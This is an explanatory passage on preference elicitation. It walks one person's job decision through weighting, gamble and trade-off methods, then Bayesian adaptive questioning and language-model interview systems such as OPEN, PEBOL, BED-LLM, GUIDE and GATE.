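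The method assumes that Ana can compare improvements as different as these, and that the worth of one doesn't depend on the others. It also requires her to consider options with all attributes but one at their worst. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) objects that such options can be unnatural, and uses a generalisation that lets an expert compare more realistic outcomes. The expert can also leave some comparisons vague, which produces a set of acceptable weights instead of a single one.

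The points can also be biased. In the 1995 range experiments, swing weights responded to the range, but less than they should have. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes earlier work on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number. When people used swing weighting on a task with known correct weights, they gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones.

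The system can check Ana's points with the trade-off procedure, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in 1976. It asks for amounts instead of points. Starting from the job that is worst on everything, how far would income have to rise to be as good as going from no days to 20? If Ana says €60,000, which scores 0.6 on the income scale, then

w₂ = 0.6 × w₁

This agrees with her 60 points. An answer of €50,000 for the interest of the work would likewise match her 40 points. Sun and colleagues suspected that anchoring affects this procedure too, because people start at the worst salary and stop adjusting too soon. If Ana stopped at €55,000 when asked about family time, her weights would become 0.53, 0.26 and 0.21. In an experiment with 336 participants choosing an apartment, anchoring significantly affected the weights. Adding comparisons with the least important attribute reduced the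 effect.

### The standard gamble

None of these questions involves risk, and the Government Analysis Function's guide notes that such value scales leave out a person's attitude to it. The standard gamble brings it in. The system offers Ana a choice between a certain salary of €50,000 and a gamble that pays €80,000 with probability p and €30,000 otherwise, with everything else the same. She takes the gamble at p = 0.8 and refuses it at 0.4. The system adjusts p until she can't choose, which happens at 0.6. With the utility of €80,000 set to 1 and that of €30,000 set to 0, the two sides are equal when

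u(€50,000) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

On the straight line, €50,000 scored only 0.4. The gamble pays €60,000 on average, so Ana gives up €10,000 for certainty. She may dislike risk, or extra money may matter less to her the more she has. We can't tell from the gamble how much each contributes, but both matter to what she should do when the outcome is uncertain. Health economists use the same format when they ask a patient to choose between living on with an illness and taking an imaginary treatment that cures with probability p and otherwise kills.

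John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, Ana prefers one or is indifferent. If moving and staying are on a par in Chang's sense, she fails this condition.
- **Transitivity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. She fails this condition if no chance of a better life, however high, could justify any risk of her parent dying alone.
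- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A, whatever C is.

The method relies most on independence, which lets the system replace any outcome with a gamble Ana finds equally good. Suppose absorbing work is as good to her as a 0.9 chance of the best outcome, and routine work is as good as a 0.5 chance, with the worst outcome otherwise. An even chance of either kind of work is then as good as a 0.7 chance of the best outcome. The system can reduce every option in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, which is the option's expected utility. The values 0 and 1 for the worst and best outcomes are arbitrary, but choosing them fixes every other utility.

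Many people violate independence in experiments by giving certainty extra weight. If Ana treats a 0.6 chance as though it were 0.5, she will demand p = 0.6 when €50,000 has a utility of 0.5. Standard gambles can therefore overstate the utility of the certain option.

### The time trade-off

Health economists devised the time trade-off to avoid asking about probabilities. Suppose Ana's parent has a painful hip. An interviewer asks whether ten years with the pain would be better or worse than a shorter life without it, and varies the length of the shorter life until the two seem equal. If that happens at eight years, living with the pain has a utility of 8/10 = 0.8, where full health is 1 and death is 0.

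This calculation assumes that every year counts equally. If Ana's parent values each year 5% less than the one before, the two years given up at the end of life are worth less than two average years, and the utility should be about 0.84. People who refuse to give up any time, perhaps for religious reasons or because they want to see a grandchild grow up, get a utility of 1 even if the pain is severe. The format also suits lasting conditions better than single events such as moving house. Ana could say how many years near her parent she would exchange for ten years far away, but her answer would depend on what else happened in those years.

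### Pairwise comparison

Choosing between two things is easier than naming a number. If Ana prefers moving to staying, the system learns that her weights satisfy

0.5w₁ − 0.7w₂ + 0.2w₃ > 0

where each coefficient is the difference between the two options' scores. The answer rules out all weights on one side of a line and says nothing about which of the remaining weights is hers. Further comparisons between invented jobs shrink the region. The calculation assumes that she answers without error, unless the system also models how often people choose the option they like less.

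Ana can also compare attributes in pairs. In the analytic hierarchy process, the best-known method of this kind, she says how many times as important one attribute is as another. If she says that income matters twice as much as family time and family time twice as much as interest, income should matter four times as much as interest. If she says three times instead, the method finds compromise weights of 0.54 for income, 0.30 for family time and 0.16 for interest. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (2020) prefers this method to direct weighting because the overlapping answers give more consistent weights. But Ana can answer consistently and still ignore the range of each attribute. If she compares "income" with "family time" by name, her ratios mean as little as her ratings out of 10, so the system should have her compare swings. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 3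 for three attributes to 45 for ten.

### Discrete choice and conjoint tasks

In a discrete choice experiment, Ana picks between invented jobs that differ in several attributes, such as one paying €60,000 with 6 days a month and fairly dull work, and one paying €45,000 with 15 days and absorbing work. The designer varies the levels of these attributes between tasks so that a statistical model can estimate how much each level adds to an option's appeal. "Conjoint" is the broader name for methods that infer the value of attributes from ratings, rankings, choices or other judgments of whole options. *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* (Louviere, Hensher and Swait, 2007) connects these methods to a theory in which each choice reflects utility plus a random component.

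These tasks resemble real decisions, but the usual models assume that people weigh all the attributes against one another. Carenini and Poole (2002), in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, point out that people often take a shortcut by discarding every option that misses a cutoff on the most important attribute, then repeating this with the next. If Ana rejects every job below €45,000 without reading further, the model will represent her cutoff as a very large weight on income. Researchers also usually pool answers from many people, so the results reveal little about any one of them. *Advancing Preference Elicitation Techniques for Rare Diseases and Limited Sample Populations* compared four methods for small samples, including discrete choice, and found that none was consistently best.

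Different question formats can produce different weights for the same people. In *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium did both exercises. Survival ranked first in both, but the overall rankings differed significantly, and the discrete choice weights were further apart. Some of the difference may arise because the researchers used a fixed formula to convert each swing ranking into weights. Anyone who ranks three attributes gets weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, whether they value the swings almost equally or very differently.

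### When the numbers can be added up

A weighted sum is valid only if Ana's trade-offs among any set of attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. This is Keeney and Raiffa's condition of mutual preferential independence. According to the Government Analysis Function's guide, a practical sign that the condition fails is that the person says "it depends".

Suppose Ana is choosing a flat in the new city, and the job may come with a company car. Without a car, she prefers the flat by the station because she can get to her parent easily. With a car, she prefers the quiet suburb. A weighted sum gives each location a fixed contribution, so it ranks the two flats the same way whether or not she has a car. No choice of weights can reproduce her preferences, and a system that fits weights anyway will recommend the wrong flat in one case.

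The numbers add up again if the system uses different attributes. What Ana cares about is quiet and an easy journey to her parent. Give the journey a weight of 0.6 and quiet a weight of 0.4:

| | Journey | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station, with or without car | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Suburb without car | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Suburb with car | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.84 |

For gambles, adding utilities takes a stronger condition. Consider two coin tosses. The first gives Ana either high pay and plenty of family time or neither, and the second gives her one or the other but never both. Each toss gives her an even chance of high pay and an even chance of family time, so an additive utility function makes them equal. Ana may prefer the second toss because it guarantees her at least one good thing. Keeney and Raiffa allow for this with a product term:

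U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.6, having either good thing alone gives a utility of 0.6 and having both gives 1, so the first toss is worth 0.5 and the second 0.6. However, the system has to ask more questions to find the extra constant.

### Asking for objectives before options

In his 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney distinguished fundamental objectives from means objectives, much as Schurz distinguishes fundamental from derived values. As Carenini and Poole explain, Keeney held that independence almost always fails because a fundamental objective is missing or a means objective has replaced it. In Ana's case, the station and the car had replaced the objective of an easy journey. In one of Keeney's examples, preferences about this year's unemployment depend on last year's because the underlying objective is to avoid job losses.

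Keeney's larger proposal was to ask about objectives before looking at the options. Someone who receives an attractive job offer usually compares it with their present job. He would have them first work out what they want from a job, then look for jobs that provide it. A system can do this by asking Ana why each thing she mentions matters until she names something she wants for its own sake, then asking how else she could get it.

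Ana might realise in this way that she could ask the new firm to let her work from home for half of each month. Suppose it agrees to €65,000, she gets 14 days with her parent, and the work scores 0.6. Her scores are then 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The total is 0.68 whether her weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and in both cases it beats moving and staying. More precise weights would only have helped her choose between those two worse options. The approach assumes that people can say what they want before they see what is available, which may be hard in an unfamiliar decision. Ana might not realise she wants to work from home until somebody offers it.

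### Choosing a format

| Format | Effort | What an answer provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Low | A number | Ignores the range when used for weights |
| Swing weighting | Moderate | A number tied to a range | Extreme cases, anchoring |
| Standard gamble | High | A utility that includes attitude to risk | Extra weight on certainty |
| Time trade-off | High | A utility for a lasting condition | Assumes all years count equally |
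| Pairwise comparison | Low per question, but many questions | A limit on the weights | Little information per answer |
| Discrete choice | Moderate per question, and many questions | A limit involving several attributes | Shortcuts, reliance on pooled answers |

*Preference elicitation* (Fisher and Chapman, 2025) reviews simple choices and matching questions, in which people state the point where two things become equal. A choice can at best halve the range of possible answers, so it takes four good choices to place Ana's 0.6 within an interval of about 0.06. A matching question would get the number in one answer, but it is harder to answer. The paper also covers multiple price lists, which are a compromise. Ana would see the certain €50,000 beside a column of gambles with rising values of p, and mark the row where she switches to the gamble.

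Formats also differ in how much answers vary at random. *Noise and Bias in Eliciting Preferences* (Hey, Morone and Schmidt) compares pairwise choice with three kinds of matching question and argues that the best format depends on the relative size of noise and bias. Asking more questions can average out random errors, but it can't remove a bias that affects every answer in the same direction.

The format with the fewest questions isn't always best for the person. Carenini and Poole argue that people often work out their preferences while answering, so a system that shortens the interview by using data from similar users may produce a correct profile that the person doesn't recognise. Ana might then reject good advice because she never had to think about what a day with her parent is worth to her.

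A system can also mix question formats. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that recommends investments after a conversation, with language models playing five kinds of investor. It measured regret, the utility lost by taking the recommended option instead of the best one for that investor. Through the first five questions, a version that mixed question types did at least as well as one limited to pairwise choices. After 15 questions, the pairwise version had lower regret for two of the five investors, because the mixed version sometimes asked a late question that made an already accurate profile less accurate.

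## How a program chooses the next question

A program could put the same list of questions to everyone, but this wastes time. If Ana's first answers show that interesting work matters little to her, five more questions about it will hardly change the advice. In adaptive elicitation, the program chooses each question in light of the answers so far. Most such programs run the same loop:

1. Give a probability to each set of weights the person might have.
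2. Score every candidate question by how useful its answer is likely to be.
3. Ask the question with the highest score.
4. Revise the probabilities in light of the answer.
5. Stop if no remaining question is worth asking. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Researchers call this Bayesian preference elicitation, after Bayes' rule, which does the work in step 4.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose the program has narrowed Ana's weights for income, family time and interest to two possible sets, each with a probability of 0.5. She should stay if the even weights (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2) are right, and move if the income-heavy weights (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) are. A real program keeps hundreds of possible sets, but the arithmetic is the same.

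The program asks Ana to choose between two invented jobs with equally interesting work. One pays €80,000 and leaves her no days with her parent, and the other pays €30,000 and leaves her 20 days a month. The jobs have the same utility with the even weights, but with the income-heavy weights the well-paid job has a utility 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 higher.

People sometimes choose the option with the lower utility, especially when the two are close. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the difference in utility into a probability of choosing A over B:

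P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)/T))

The noise parameter T measures how erratic the person's choices are. If T is close to zero, she nearly always picks the better option, and if it is very large, she picks almost at random. With T = 0.1, Ana picks the well-paid job with probability 0.50 with the even weights and 0.88 with the income-heavy ones.

Say she picks the well-paid job. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each set of weights by the probability of this answer given those weights, then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

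P(w | answer) = P(answer | w) × P(w) / P(answer)

This gives the income-heavy weights a probability of 0.88 × 0.5 / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.5), or about 0.64. If she had picked the other job, their probability would have dropped to 0.19. That answer would have changed the probability more, because someone with income-heavy weights would give it only 12% of the time.

### Expected information gain

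To score a question before asking it, the program needs a measure of its own uncertainty. The usual one is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. A question's expected information gain is how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about the person's profile, averaged over the possible answers r:

EIG(q) = H(now) − Σ P(r) × H(after r)

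If Ana picks the well-paid job (probability 0.69), the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.94. If she picks the other job, it falls to 0.71. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.87, so the question gains about 0.13 bits. A question that trades the full range of income against the full range of interest gains only about 0.01 bits, because she would probably choose income with either set of weights (probabilities 0.88 and 0.95).

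The program could also ask whether she would rather move or stay. This gains about 0.06 bits, less than half as much as the question about invented jobs. Moving and staying have similar utilities under both sets of weights, so her answer depends more on chance. Extreme invented options can therefore be more informative than the real ones, though they may be harder to imagine.

A simpler rule, uncertainty sampling, is to ask about whichever preference the program is least sure of. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) contrasts this with information gain, which also counts what an answer reveals about other preferences. If people who want to work from home usually also want more time with their families, the program can learn about both from one question.

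### Better knowledge or better advice

Information gain rewards any reduction in uncertainty about the weights, even one that couldn't affect the advice. The expected value of information counts only improvements in the recommendation. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines it as

EVOI(q) = Σ P(r) × EU*(after r) − EU*(now)

where EU* is the expected utility of the best recommendation the program can make. Before any question, moving has an expected utility of 0.615 and staying 0.595, so the program would recommend moving. If Ana then chose family time over income, staying would become better by about 0.017. This happens 31% of the time, so the question is worth 0.31 × 0.017, or about 0.005. At the rate worked out earlier for the income-heavy weights, that is about €500 a year.

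By this measure, asking Ana whether she would rather move or stay is worth nothing, because the program would tell her to move whatever she answered. If she says "stay", the probability of the income-heavy weights falls to 0.34, but moving remains the better recommendation until that probability falls below one third. With utilities this close, the noise parameter makes one answer weak evidence. The threshold is below one half because Ana would gain more by moving if the income-heavy weights are right than she would lose if they are wrong.

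A second, independent answer of the same kind would lower the probability to 0.21 and change the advice. The calculation misses this because it covers only the next question. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) explains that the best sequence of questions would balance the burden on the person against the improvement in the decision. That sequence is very difficult to compute, so programs usually choose the best single question instead.

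Minimax regret does without probabilities. As *RIGA* (2023) defines it, an option's maximum regret is the most the person could lose by taking it instead of the best alternative, over all the weights that are still possible:

MR(x) = max [u(x′, w) − u(x, w)], over all alternatives x′ and weights w

The program recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. Moving would fall 0.04 short of Ana's best option if she has the even weights, and staying would fall 0.08 short if she has the income-heavy ones, so the program again recommends moving. In the standard version, each answer rules out all the weights that contradict it. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes a strategy that compares the current recommendation with the option that could beat it by the most, and asks about whatever could reduce that regret most. Asking Ana to choose between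 moving and staying fits this strategy well because, if she never makes mistakes, either answer rules out one set of weights and leaves no regret.

| Question to Ana | Information gain (bits) | Value of information | Maximum regret afterwards, if she makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income or family time? | 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.04 or 0, depending on her answer |
| Income or interest? | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.04 |
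| Move or stay? | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

Information gain and the value of information both rank the first question highest, but they rank the other two in opposite orders. Minimax regret ranks the third question highest because it treats her answer as certain.

Ignoring probabilities can also lead to a different recommendation. If the program were 90% sure of the even weights, staying would have the higher expected utility, by 0.615 to 0.587. Minimax regret would still recommend moving, since it counts the unlikely weights as much as the likely ones. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) avoids this by averaging the regret over the possible weights according to their probabilities. The expected regret is then 0.036 for moving and 0.008 for staying.

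The criteria differ most when one option is best whatever the weights. Suppose the new firm agrees to let Ana work from home for half of each month, an option that scored 0.68 with both sets of weights. Her maximum regret is now zero and no question can improve the decision, yet the question about income and family time would still gain 0.13 bits. A program that only has to advise her on this decision should stop. A program that will advise her again may have reason to continue. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) aims to learn the weights because the available policies will change, and notes that low regret for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another. If the firm withdrew the work-from-home offer, a program that had stopped asking still couldn't tell whether Ana should move or stay.

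A program can also choose questions based on what it will have to predict. *VISTA* (2026) selects the survey questions expected to be most informative about the person's answers to particular other questions, rather than about their whole profile.

### When to stop

A program that uses the value of information should stop when the best remaining question is worth less than the trouble of answering it, but this requires valuing Ana's time in units of utility. With minimax regret, the program stops once the maximum regret falls below a tolerance. If Ana could accept a loss of 0.05, the program wouldn't need to ask her anything, because she can lose at most 0.04 by moving. *VISTA* stops when the best remaining score falls below a set fraction of the best score at the start, so some people answer more questions than others.

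The choice of question type also depends on how much effort each type takes to answer. *QUIVER* (2026) chooses between pairwise choices and questions in which the person adjusts one quantity. It treats an adjustment as taking 1.15 times as much effort as a choice, so it asks for an adjustment only when the expected information is at least 15% greater. A choice reveals little when one option is clearly better, whereas the information from an adjustment doesn't depend on how far apart the options are.

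### Language models join the loop

The methods so far have required a person to list the attributes, score the options and write the questions. An analyst can do this for one kind of decision, but not for every subject people might bring to a program. Language models can do much of this work. Several systems combine them with an explicit probability model, while others let the language model conduct the interview freely without one.

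*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) introduced OPEN, which learns what news a person likes to read. The language model GPT-4 lists ten features of articles, such as whether they discuss science, and ranks them by likely importance. OPEN represents its uncertainty with particles, a sample of possible weights for these features that it revises after every answer. It considers the 990 possible pairs of imaginary articles with two features each and picks the one with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 then turns the pair into a readable question with examples, and OPEN uses the Bradley-Terry model to interpret the answer.

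About 40 people per condition answered questions for five minutes and then chose between the articles in 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. OPEN's probability model predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did from a transcript of the same answers. OPEN's questions also worked better than pairwise questions that GPT-4 chose by itself. Predictions were much worse when the questions listed bare features that people had to interpret themselves. However, when GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions far outperformed pairwise ones, which suggests that asking only about pairs limited OPEN. The study covered only one low-stakes subject, but it tested real people, which is rare in this literature.

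Austin, Korikov and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation*, did without weights. Their program, PEBOL, stores a separate probability distribution for how much the person likes each item. It asks yes-or-no questions such as whether they want films with patriotic themes. A second language model then estimates how well each film's description fits the answer, as a number m between 0 and 1. The distribution for each film is a Beta distribution with two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). Both parameters start at 1, and after each answer

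α becomes α + m, and β becomes β + (1 − m)

The estimate for a film that fits the first answer with m = 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 1.9/3, or about 0.63. PEBOL bases its next question on a film that the person may well like or whose estimate is still uncertain. In one version, it draws a random value from every film's distribution and picks the film with the highest value. This makes sense when the aim is to find one good film quickly, because asking about films the person would clearly dislike wastes time.

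In simulations, each user liked one of 100 items. A program scored 1 if it always ranked that item first and 0.5 if it always ranked it second. After ten questions about restaurants, PEBOL scored 0.27 and the best language model without a probability model scored 0.17. PEBOL's lead was much smaller for films (0.18 to 0.15) and recipes (0.17 to 0.16). PEBOL would suit Ana less well, because it would record how much she likes moving and staying but not the trade-offs behind those preferences.

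In *BED-LLM*, by Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), the language model also supplies the hypotheses. These can be anything it can write down, such as a paragraph about someone's taste in films. The model proposes many hypotheses, and the program discards those that conflict with earlier answers and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes questions and estimates, for each hypothesis, how likely each answer would be. From these estimates, the program computes the expected information gain by a second formula that is equivalent to the first:

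EIG(q) = H(answer) − average H(answer | hypothesis)

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would still be given the true hypothesis. Several earlier programs used only the first term, which is enough if a person's profile determines every answer but can mislead when answers are noisy. The answer to "Move or stay?" has an entropy of 0.99 bits and the answer to "Income or family time?" has only 0.89, so a program that used only the first term would ask Ana "Move or stay?", even though that question is less informative. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking a film lover about ice cream, where the answer is unpredictable but reveals nothing about the person's taste in films.

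*BED-LLM* tests the program mainly on 20 Questions, with language models giving the answers. When GPT-4o had to guess an animal, it succeeded in 45% of games by itself and in 93% with the program. Scoring questions by only the first term of the formula gave 88%. The success rate was 70% when GPT-4o chose from the same candidate questions by its own judgment, and 25% without the filter for inconsistent hypotheses. So checking hypotheses mattered even more than the formula. In a second test, with 200 simulated film lovers and five questions each, the program also produced better recommendations, though simply prompting the model did relatively well there. Unlike a guessed animal, a paragraph about someone's taste can be partly right in many ways.

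### GUIDE

GUIDE, the investment program from Tiwari and colleagues, combines several of these ideas. It represents an investor by 200 weighted particles, each describing how much the investor might care about dimensions such as risk tolerance or low fees. It first asks which dimensions matter to the investor, adding new ones if necessary, and then refines its estimates of how much each one matters.

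GUIDE can ask the investor to compare two portfolios, compare two dimensions directly, or confirm a rule. Each particle ranks all the portfolios, and GUIDE measures the entropy of the resulting distribution over rankings. It scores every candidate question, whatever its type, by how much the answer would reduce this entropy on average. It then selects the question with the highest score, and the language model puts only that one into words, which saves money.

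A ranking is closer to the decision than a set of weights, but it can still contain details the decision doesn't need. If Ana's list includes the home-working arrangement, both of her possible sets of weights rank it first but differ on second place. The ranking entropy is still 1 bit, even though the recommendation is already clear.

Choosing questions by raw information gain also caused practical problems. Some types of question repeatedly yielded less information than predicted, so GUIDE scales down a type's score if its recent questions have not reduced the entropy. It also marks down questions whose answers would leave nearly all the probability on a few particles, because a misleading answer would then leave the program with few alternatives.

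People also have rules that weights can't capture. An investor might say, "Nothing above 40% risk," just as Ana might refuse to live more than three hours from her parent. GUIDE treats such a statement as either a hard rule, which excludes every option that breaks it, or a soft rule, which makes weights that conflict with it less probable. If a portfolio that seems ideal would break a rule, GUIDE asks the investor whether the rule has exceptions. It also changes a hard rule to a soft one if the investor's choices keep breaking it.

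The investor can also write freely. A language model scores the statement as positive or negative on each dimension, and the program uses the scores to make a limited adjustment to the particles' probabilities. For example, "I love volatility" shifts probability towards particles with a high tolerance for risk. Free text and forced choices therefore update the same profile. The accuracy of the adjustment depends on whether the language model interprets the statement correctly, which the published tests do not measure separately.

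GUIDE stops its regular questioning when the ranking entropy has stayed low for several rounds. It then asks a few more pairwise questions, chosen because their answers could overturn the leading recommendation. If an answer does overturn it, GUIDE resumes its regular questioning.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE with five simulated investors, 75 portfolios, 50 runs and 15 turns per run. They averaged the regret over all runs and investors, with 0 meaning that the program had found the best portfolio:

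| Turn | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE with pairwise questions only | Full GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.392 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

GUIDE beat the older programs by a large margin, but the comparison favoured it in three ways. GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7 for its language steps, while OPEN and PEBOL used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. OPEN also had to describe each portfolio by ten features that were either present or absent, although the simulated investors cared about degrees of risk and return. Finally, every investor's hidden utility was a weighted sum, the form GUIDE assumes.

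Comparisons between versions of GUIDE are more informative. Tiwari and colleagues credit its good start partly to starting assumptions about people like the user, taken from a survey of real investors. But adding these assumptions to the simplest version made almost no difference to regret at turn 1 (0.444 with them, 0.442 without). Regret fell to 0.279 only when the program also asked which dimensions mattered, which fits Keeney's advice to ask about objectives first.

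The full version's regret doubled between turns 5 and 15. The stopping rule might have prevented this, but the researchers let every run continue to turn 15. No people took part, so the test can't show whether real investors would answer this many kinds of question consistently.

### When earlier answers mislead the program

Choosing each question based on earlier answers is risky if those answers were unreliable. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) examine this problem for moral preferences, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. They argue that active learning, a machine-learning method in which a program chooses its own questions, relies on three assumptions: the person's preferences stay the same during the interview, the program's model can represent them, and the answers are not too noisy.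 Psychologists have found reasons to doubt all three for moral judgments, and people's answers to repeated moral questions change. Ana's decision is also partly moral, since it involves what she owes her parent.

A change of mind is a problem for this method. Suppose Ana chooses income over family time three times in a row. The probability of the income-heavy weights rises to 0.85, and the expected gain from asking a fourth time falls from 0.13 to 0.08 bits, so the program is more likely to ask about something else. If the questions have meanwhile made her think about her parent and she now has the even weights, the program may be slow to detect the change. A program that asked at random would eventually return to the subject.

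Keswani and colleagues simulated people who answered up to 50 pairwise questions, and measured how often two adaptive methods and random questioning predicted each person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons. In one experiment, the simulated people changed partway through how much weight they gave each feature. With five features, the Bayesian adaptive method overtook random questioning within 20 further questions on average, even when the weights changed completely. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse.

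In another experiment, the program assumed a weighted sum, but the people used something else. Some followed if-then rules, such as giving priority to any patient over 50, whatever the exact age. For these people, the adaptive methods did about as well as random questions or worse when there were few features, and the Bayesian method did only slightly better than random questions when there were many. Ana's refusal to live more than three hours from her parent would cause the same difficulty for a program that stored only weights. Adaptive questions still helped when people used a weighted sum with a few interactions between features.

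The Bayesian method beat random questions even at high noise levels when the weights were stable and only the answers were erratic, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. It had almost no advantage when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next.

These were simulations, and random questions are an easy standard to beat. A developer could instead use a fixed list of questions that worked well for earlier users, which Keswani and colleagues suggest as a comparison for future work. They also suggest giving recent answers more weight or adding interactions between features to the model. Each remedy suits a particular problem, so the developer needs some idea of which problem to expect. For instance, if Ana's preferences were stable, giving her early answers less weight would only discard information.

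## Interviews conducted by language models

Most of the programs described so far ask about attributes that a developer or a language model listed beforehand. Ana can tell such a program how much income, family time and interesting work matter to her. But if she would miss her choir most, her choices between invented jobs won't reveal this unless the list includes choirs. In a free conversation, she can bring up the choir herself.

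In an interview, a person can also give reasons and state exceptions. Suppose she turns down a hypothetical job because she couldn't work night shifts. A program that records only her choice will infer that she cares less about the job's good points. If it also records her reason, it can predict that she might take the same job with day shifts. If she says "I'd go if my sister moved back home", her weights depend on a condition that a list of weights can't record. But a program has to interpret such remarks, and it can misinterpret them.

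### Generative Active Task Elicitation

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 interview people and then predict their decisions from the transcript. Their method, first posted in 2023, is called generative active task elicitation (GATE). It lets people describe what they want in their own words and asks them questions that depend on their earlier answers. People who write instructions for a language model can also use their own words, but nobody asks them about what they left out. Active learning programs only ask people to label examples from a fixed collection.

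Li and colleagues tested three types of question:

- Invented examples for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine that they might or might not want to read.
- Yes-or-no questions, such as whether they enjoy articles about health.
- Open questions, such as what their hobbies are and why they enjoy them.

Each participant got only one type. In early trials, people talked freely with the model, but it repeated itself, became incoherent, or focused on the latest answer and lost track of the task.

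Before each question, GPT-4 received a description of the task, the conversation so far, and an instruction to ask the question that would reveal the most new information. The question had to be short and free of jargon. For one task, the model also had to favor breadth over depth and not treat any answer as complete. GATE relies on the model to judge what is informative and doesn't calculate expected information gain.

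To predict a person's decision, GPT-4 received one new case and the transcript, which was its only information about that person. It returned the probability that the person would say yes. If it returned 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

The 388 participants each had five minutes to convey their preferences and then judged a set of test cases. Some chose which of 16 news and magazine articles they would like to read, some judged whether it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in 28 situations, and some judged which of 54 character strings looked like valid email addresses. The email task measures beliefs about a technical format, so it has little bearing on values. In every task, one group wrote a description of their preferences instead of answering questions. In the news task, two more groups labelled real articles picked by a program. For one group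 it picked articles at random, and for the other it picked from 15 clusters of similar articles in turn.

Li and colleagues measured, minute by minute, how much each method raised GPT-4's score above what it achieved when it knew nothing about the person. A method that worked sooner therefore got a better result. Open questions beat every alternative to GATE in the news task and beat written descriptions in the email task. In the moral task, they did about as well as written descriptions. When only the predictions after the full five minutes counted, GATE still generally did better, but the difference was not always statistically significant, so part of its benefit was speed.

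Participants found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no. Those who wrote descriptions also overestimated how much they had covered. In the news task, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test articles and at 3.9 afterwards. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one that ended in ".edu". Ana could make the same mistake by writing that she would never leave her home town, without considering a one-year post elsewhere.

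The interviews don't seem to have changed what participants wanted. For each test case, about the same share of people said yes whether they had answered GPT-4's questions or written a description. But changes in opposite directions could have canceled out, and *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities.

A model can make a wrong prediction from a good answer. One participant said that an email address does not need a full stop after the @ sign, and later accepted an address that had one. Li and colleagues treat the answer as noisy, but it is compatible with the later judgment. GPT-4 correctly predicted from the transcript that the participant would accept the address, while the newer GPT-4o predicted that they would reject it.

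### Criticising examples in a guided dialogue

If a program asked Ana to define what it means to be a good daughter, she would probably give a vague answer. She might have more to say about a particular daughter who phones every day but visits twice a year. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a dialogue around examples of this kind:

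1. The person names a value, such as respect. The system sorts recorded examples of behaviour into clusters and shows the most typical one from each.
2. The person says whether each example is respectful, and why.
3. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they could consider. The person says which of these matter. If this changes their mind, they go back to step 2.
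4. The system looks through a separate set of examples for the one it is least sure about, asks the person about it, and repeats this until its uncertainty is low enough.
5. A language model reads the whole conversation and judges new cases in the person's place.

For step 4, the system calculates its uncertainty about an example as

U = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

An example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, and one with 0.95 and 0.05 has an uncertainty of 0.1, so the system would ask about the first.

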